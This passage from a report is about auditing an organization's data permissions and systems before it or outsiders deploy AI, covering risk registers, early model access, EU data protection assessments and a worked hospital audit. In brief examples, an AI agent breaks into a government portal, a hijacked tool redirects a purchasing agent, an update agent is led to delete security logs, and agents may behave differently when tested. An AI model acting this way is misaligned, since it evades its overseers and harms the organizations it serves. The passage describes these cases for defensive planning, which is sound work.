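| Score | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Decision | Accept | Accept | Repair |

The second column is the dangerous one, because another year without an incident has made the record look slightly better just as the attack has become profitable. The record was never very informative, since a weakness with a 10% chance of causing an incident each year has a 35% chance of causing none in ten years.

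In an appendix on risk decisions in Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue gives the usual advice, calling an organization's own history "the strongest evidence you have". This is sensible when the history is bad, since a company that has fallen for several fraudulent emails is clearly vulnerable to them. A clean history is much weaker evidence of safety, especially if the organization would not have detected an intruder.

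Elsewhere, the report estimates how likely attackers are to return to a software flaw they have stopped exploiting. Across about 1,000 flaws over six years, the likelihood roughly halved after 30 quiet days, again at 90 days, and again at around nine months. After about a year, it was no higher than for a flaw that nobody had exploited. Verizon explains that attackers can maintain only so many attacks at once, and warns that AI "could upend" this assumption. If it does, it may no longer be safe to leave a flaw until last because it has been quiet for a year.

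Risk registers that rate likelihood by the attacker's skill have a related problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study by Anthropic staff of real misuse, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) question whether technical sophistication is still a good measure of how dangerous an attacker is. The FortiGate attacker would have scored low on technical sophistication.

Scoring from cost has its own weaknesses. The 4 in the last column is a judgement, and it could be too high if attackers are unlikely to find the server or already have more victims than they can handle. Vauda doubts that anyone can now predict next year's losses from past frequencies, but still thinks such estimates help an organization decide what to fix first. The housing association can see that the old emails should no longer be near the bottom of its list without knowing whether its risk is 5% or 30% a year.

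## What to audit before deploying AI, and before others do

The invented housing association's old emails became worth stealing even though it had not introduced any AI tools. An organization that looks for weaknesses only before its own AI rollout may therefore look too late.

### Two triggers

An organization's own AI deployment can turn a dormant weakness into a live hazard, because it lets staff, and any agents the organization runs, go through its files faster. A more capable model that becomes available elsewhere can have the same effect, because outsiders can then break in, read stolen files or identify people in published text more easily.

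An organization can delay its own AI rollout until it has fixed its weaknesses, but it has no control over when others deploy AI and may get no warning. OpenAI had never offered customers the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so Services Australia could not have prepared by watching for new products.

Even a company that has decided against workplace AI has a good reason to restrict access to its overshared folders now, as well as to secure its internet-facing systems. A thief who steals an employee's password also gets that employee's permissions, and can use any AI model to read the files.

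Besides ordering the stocktake of old government systems, Australian officials have begun to give similar advice. On April 30, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) urged organizations to improve their security basics "now, not later". In August guidance for company boards, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned that new models "may rapidly invalidate" the level of risk an organization has chosen to accept. It suggested that directors ask what assumptions underlie their risk assessments, and whether managers are putting off repairs because a weakness seems minor or hard to reach.

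Directors can get a useful answer only if somebody wrote the assumptions down. A risk register could have a column for why the organization accepted each risk. The housing association might have written that reading 300,000 emails would take a person two and a half years. When a much better model comes out, staff can check that column in an afternoon for reasons that no longer hold. Repeating the whole audit each time would be impractical, since companies release leading models every few months.

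### How much warning developers give

Developers can give defenders some warning by providing a new model to a small group before everyone else, which is called staged release. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing. A company can also keep one version of a model restricted after the public launch, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

The US government also wants early access. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directed officials to design a voluntary framework and to develop a classified test of AI models' cybersecurity abilities. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government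 would choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners receive the model, not when the public does. The order doesn't guarantee the partners any minimum head start over the public. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Even a month is shorter than the median time for a full repair in Verizon's data.

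Small organizations may gain more from other parts of the order, because few of them are likely to become trusted partners. The order told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools. It also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which to patch first. The clearinghouse could reduce duplicate reports to maintainers, but all of this depends on funding from Congress.

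In August, the government finalized its framework for testing AI models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A hospital or software company therefore can't look up how the government selects partners or how much time they get.

Outsiders also disagree about whether the framework is voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a licensing requirement. But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is voluntary "in name only". Days after the order, the federal government suddenly banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, and the Brennan Center (2026), an American legal policy institute, thought the ban might preview how the government would regulate. If officials can hold up a release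 in practice, defenders may get more time than the order provides, but they can't plan on it.

Early access also covers only some of the weaknesses in the eight cases. The classified test measures cybersecurity abilities, so a model that was much better only at identifying people from interview transcripts would not qualify. Developers who stay out of the framework can release models whenever they like. A trusted partner may find and fix a flaw in software that a hospital bought, but it won't discover that the hospital left its personnel folder open to all staff.

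### The assessment European law requires

Before it deploys AI, an organization in the EU will often have to do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires this written risk analysis when a planned use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. European regulators list nine warning signs, and an organization should usually consider a DPIA if two of them apply. If the risk would still be high with the planned safeguards in place, the organization must consult its regulator before starting.

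Danish officials found at least four of the nine signs in their government's planned use of Copilot: sensitive data, large-scale use, vulnerable people and new technology. Økonomistyrelsen, a government finance agency, wrote the resulting 245-page assessment, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), with the state's IT provider and updated it on February 23, 2026. The assessment covers internal work such as summarizing reports, a support chat for employees, and help with individual citizens' cases, including drafting decisions. It excludes criminal cases, national health registers, asylum cases and some other sensitive areas.

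The officials identified 11 risks and concluded that safeguards would reduce the overall risk to between low and medium, so the authorities would not have to consult the regulator. The agency's data protection officer noted that a considerable part of this reduction relies on instructions, staff conduct and human checks, and cited nine of the 11 risks as examples. The NTNU team had doubted that relying on these would work. The Danish officer accepted the conclusion, but only if authorities carry out the safeguards.

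None of the 11 risks is specifically about Copilot bringing up an overshared file. Each authority has to document for itself how it restricts data to the people who need it for their work, and which data Copilot should not reach. It also needs a plan to stop using Copilot if changes in the product make its use unlawful. The officer therefore warned that the document can't by itself prove that any one authority's use is lawful, and recommended a local supplement.

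In December 2024, SURF, the Dutch IT cooperative for education and research, identified four high risks in Copilot and advised institutions not to let people use it, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). After negotiations with Microsoft, SURF withdrew that advice in September 2025 and recommended caution instead. Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the data protection assessment, reports two medium risks and nine low ones in *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025).

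One medium risk was that Microsoft kept coded usage data for 18 months. The other was wrong or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers. In an example reported by PPC Land, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but gave the same source for all five. According to Kimmijser, SURF and the Dutch government reassessed the product in 2026 and did not change their advice.

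The downgrade was a response to changes Microsoft had made or promised. Privacy Company stressed that the low ratings apply only if each institution takes the recommended measures, including setting clear rules on use and blocking Copilot's access to web search. A university whose personnel files were open to all staff would still have had that problem after the downgrade.

A DPIA examines what an organization does with personal data, so it is better suited to assessing the organization's own AI rollout than somebody else's new model. But the regulation requires a review, where necessary, when the risk changes, and a change in what outsiders can do could count. An organization without a DPIA still has a general duty to keep personal data secure.

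### Official advice on agents

Permission mistakes can do more damage when an AI system can act as well as answer. On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether to drop a repetitive task of little value instead of automating it.

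In one example, an organization gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only at the start. An intruder takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job is finished. Organizations should introduce agents in stages and require human approval for actions with serious consequences. The people who design or run the system should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that decides for itself could leave out the dangerous ones.

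This advice is stricter than the Danish assessment, which lets Copilot draft decisions about citizens. The two are compatible if an official checks the draft and makes the decision. They are harder to reconcile if officials approve drafts without reading them, a risk the Danish data protection officer expected to grow.

| Measure | Binding? | Trigger it mainly addresses | What the organization must still decide |
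|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Yes | Own rollout | Which safeguards make the risk acceptable |
| SURF assessment | No | Own rollout | Which tasks to allow |
| Danish assessment | No, each authority must add to it | Own rollout | Who and what gets access |
| Joint guidance on agents | No | Own rollout | Which tasks are low-risk |
| Australian guidance for boards | No | Other people's models | Which weaknesses to repair first |

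### The audit step by step

An organization can cover both triggers in one audit. The last column below lists results that should stop a deployment or a planned release or purchase.

| Step | What to check | Who checks | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | What data and systems exist, how old they are and who owns them | IT staff with each department | Personal data that the tool could reach and nobody is responsible for |
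| Permissions and accounts | Folders open to broad groups, and accounts nobody uses | IT staff find them, and data owners decide who needs access | Sensitive files open to people who don't need them, or working accounts of people who have left |
| Retention and deletion | Records kept past their deletion date | Records manager and lawyer | Expired records that the tool could search |
| Trial of the assistant | What ordinary accounts can bring up | Authorised testers, with the data protection officer | Any confidential data shown to someone who shouldn't see it |
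| Internet-facing systems | Missing patches, weak logins and unsupported software | Security staff or an outside firm | A serious flaw that staff can't fix or isolate |
| Data releases | Whether people in published or planned releases are identifiable | Data owner and a specialist | An identifiable person in a planned release |
| Laboratory orders | Whether suppliers screen, and who can order DNA or use a synthesiser | Biosafety officer | A supplier that can't show it screens, or a machine anyone can use |
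| Logs and warnings | Whether logs show which files the tool opened, and how soon staff read a warning | Security staff, with someone else sending a test message | No usable record, or a warning that nobody reads overnight |

The inventory has to come before the permissions review because nobody can check access to a system they have forgotten. An outside scan of the organization's internet addresses is a good test of the inventory. If it finds an unlisted server, there may be others. Staff can start on the internet-facing systems at once, since outsiders won't wait for the rest of the audit. NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI*, a checklist from New Zealand's cybersecurity agency, recommends replacing or isolating old systems where possible and installing patches automatically where this would cause little disruption.

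Software can list the folders that everyone can open, but only someone who knows the work can decide who needs them. The permissions review should include supplier and program accounts, like the credential Barracuda forgot to revoke. The Australian guidance for boards also recommends regularly searching shared files for stored passwords. Deleting expired records before the review saves time because nobody has to decide who may read them.

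The organization can ask some long-serving staff to run the trial with their own accounts, because stale permissions build up over years and a new account would not have them. The testers should begin with everyday requests, which may bring up sensitive files by accident, and then ask directly about matters such as pay or sick leave. They need written permission, and should record where each sensitive file was without copying its contents.

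The specialist checks data releases with the re-identification test that Lermen and colleagues recommend. If an old release fails, the organization should consider warning the people whose data it contains. Laboratories should check who can still order through their institution's account with a DNA supplier, as former staff may have kept access. In the United States, federally funded laboratories will also have to use approved suppliers. A DNA supplier should check that its screening software is up to date and that someone follows up flagged orders.

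The logs must be stored where an agent can't alter them. In another example from the joint guidance, an organization lets an agent that installs updates write to almost any file, and a dishonest employee gets the agent to delete security logs. Logs of an assistant's answers also record what employees asked, so the organization needs a legal basis for reading them.

Before the audit starts, managers should agree on which results would stop the deployment, and someone other than the project's leader should have the power to stop it. By the time the results arrive, the organization may have already paid for the licences and announced a launch date. In the Danish assessment, managers can approve a project, approve it with conditions or refuse it. Conditional approval is useful because managers who can only say yes or no may approve a project with known faults.

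### A hospital with 5,000 staff

Suppose a hospital in the EU wants to give all 5,000 of its staff an AI assistant that can search their files and email. The licences would cost €300 a person each year, or €1.5 million in total. The hospital spends eight weeks on the audit. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Step | What the hospital finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 62 storage areas, three of them with no owner | Assigns owners and keeps the three out of the assistant's reach |
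| Permissions and accounts | 3,000 folders open to everyone, 90 of them with patient or personnel data, and 500 working accounts of former staff | Restricts the 90 folders and disables the accounts |
| Retention and deletion | Job applications that it should have deleted years ago | Deletes them after a legal check |
| Trial of the assistant | Confidential data in 15 of 500 answers | Stops, makes repairs and repeats the trial |
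| Internet-facing systems | An old appointment server that no longer gets patches | Takes it offline the same day |
| Data releases | Six identifiable patients in 400 interviews due for publication | Withholds the interviews |
| Laboratory orders | An old DNA synthesiser in an unlocked room | Locks the room and restricts who can use the machine |
| Logs and warnings | Nobody reads a test warning sent at 6 p.m. on Friday until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later | Puts someone on call |

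The server, the interviews, the synthesiser and the unread warning would have needed attention even if the hospital had never considered an assistant.

In the repeat trial, 20 testers again ask 25 questions each, and none of the 500 answers contains confidential data. This is encouraging, but it doesn't justify giving the assistant to everyone. If one answer in 1,000 still exposed confidential data, a trial of this size would miss the problem about 61% of the time. At that rate, 5,000 employees asking ten questions each per day would see about 50 exposures a day.

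The hospital therefore gives the assistant only to 600 people in purchasing, building maintenance, communications and training, whose email rarely concerns patients or personnel matters. It limits the assistant's file searches to 40 sites that staff have checked. A Microsoft setting restricts which shared sites Copilot can search, although the Danish officials could not establish whether the restriction can vary by task. The hospital does not allow agents that send messages or change records.

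After two months, the hospital will examine the logs and the testers' reports. Another department can join once its own folders pass the audit. Wards, payroll and the personnel department will come last, if at all. Each new use needs its own entry in the DPIA. The hospital can't simply reuse the Danish DPIA, which was written for government offices and excludes some kinds of health data.

The drawback of this caution is that 4,400 employees will have to wait for a tool that might save them time, and some may use an unapproved chatbot in the meantime. The hospital can offer them an approved chatbot that can't access its files, but it can't be sure that nobody will paste patient details into it. If the hospital finds from its logs that this happens often, waiting may become riskier than extending the assistant to another well-prepared department.

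### Cost and audit fatigue

The hospital's audit takes four employees eight weeks, which costs €48,000 at €1,500 a week each. Outside testers cost another €30,000. Sixty managers spend four hours each deciding who needs which folders, adding €9,600 at €40 an hour. The total of €87,600 is about 6% of the yearly licence fee for all staff, but almost half the fee for the 600 who get the assistant. Charging the whole amount to the assistant would be misleading, because much of the work was already overdue.

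A clinic with 20 employees can't afford an audit like this. It can still turn on two-factor login, delete old records, close unused accounts and ask its IT supplier who reads security warnings at night. It could also choose an AI assistant with no access to its files, which would make the trial unnecessary.

Managers' attention may be harder to find than money. Spending five minutes on each of the hospital's 3,000 open folders would take them 250 hours. If software first searches for sensitive data and flags 90 folders, reviewing those takes seven and a half hours, though the search will miss some sensitive folders. A manager who has to confirm hundreds of permissions every quarter will probably start approving them all without looking, which would leave the same folders open even though every permission had been signed off.

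Expiry dates on access permissions can help. If access to a sensitive folder ends after a year unless somebody renews it, access that a manager forgets about will lapse. In a hospital, this could lock a nurse out of something she needs at 3 a.m., so the hospital needs an emergency route, with a record of who used it. Managers may also start approving renewals without checking them, but people who have changed jobs have little reason to ask for one.

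### False assurance

An audit describes an organization as it was on the day of the audit. Statsbygg's permissions error came only a month after a cleanup, and suppliers change their products after customers have approved them. A short automatic check every week may therefore prevent more harm than a thorough review once a year.

The joint guidance warns that an agent may behave differently during a test than in real use, and that current tests only partly capture real conditions. An agent that behaves well in a trial should therefore still start with narrow permissions.

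An organization can also complete the paperwork without doing the checks it describes. Microsoft's *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025) is a reasonable starting point because it broadly follows a sample from the Irish regulator. But Microsoft wants to sell Copilot, and a customer could fill in every field without opening a single folder. Government rules can fail in the same way. Australian agencies must meet a set standard for patching, yet iTnews notes that the national auditor has faulted their patching in past reviews.

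### Whether audits reduce incidents

The evidence for repairs is stronger than the evidence for the audits that lead to them. The FortiGate attacker, for example, generally failed against organizations that had made the repairs. An audit prevents nothing until someone acts on it. Two years after auditors had criticized Services Australia's incident handling, a warning from OpenAI sat unread at the agency.

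The joint guidance on agents reflects the experience of agencies that investigate many attacks, but it contains no figures on how many incidents its measures prevent. Such figures would be hard to collect. If a hospital recorded two exposures in the year before it had proper logs and 20 in the year after, it might well have become safer and simply be detecting more of the exposures that occur. Organizations that choose to audit themselves are also likely to be more careful in other ways, so comparing them with the rest would make audits look more effective than they are.

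A group of hospitals could test more fairly whether audits reduce exposure by auditing its sites in random order. Before the first audit, researchers would place 100 harmless dummy files in badly protected folders at each site, without telling the auditors. Testers would later ask the AI assistant the same questions at every site. If it brought up 30 of the dummy files at an average unaudited site and five at an average audited one, the audits would have reduced exposure by about five sixths. Serious break-ins are too rare for such a trial to measure the effect on them, so the group would learn more about its own assistant than about protection against outsiders.
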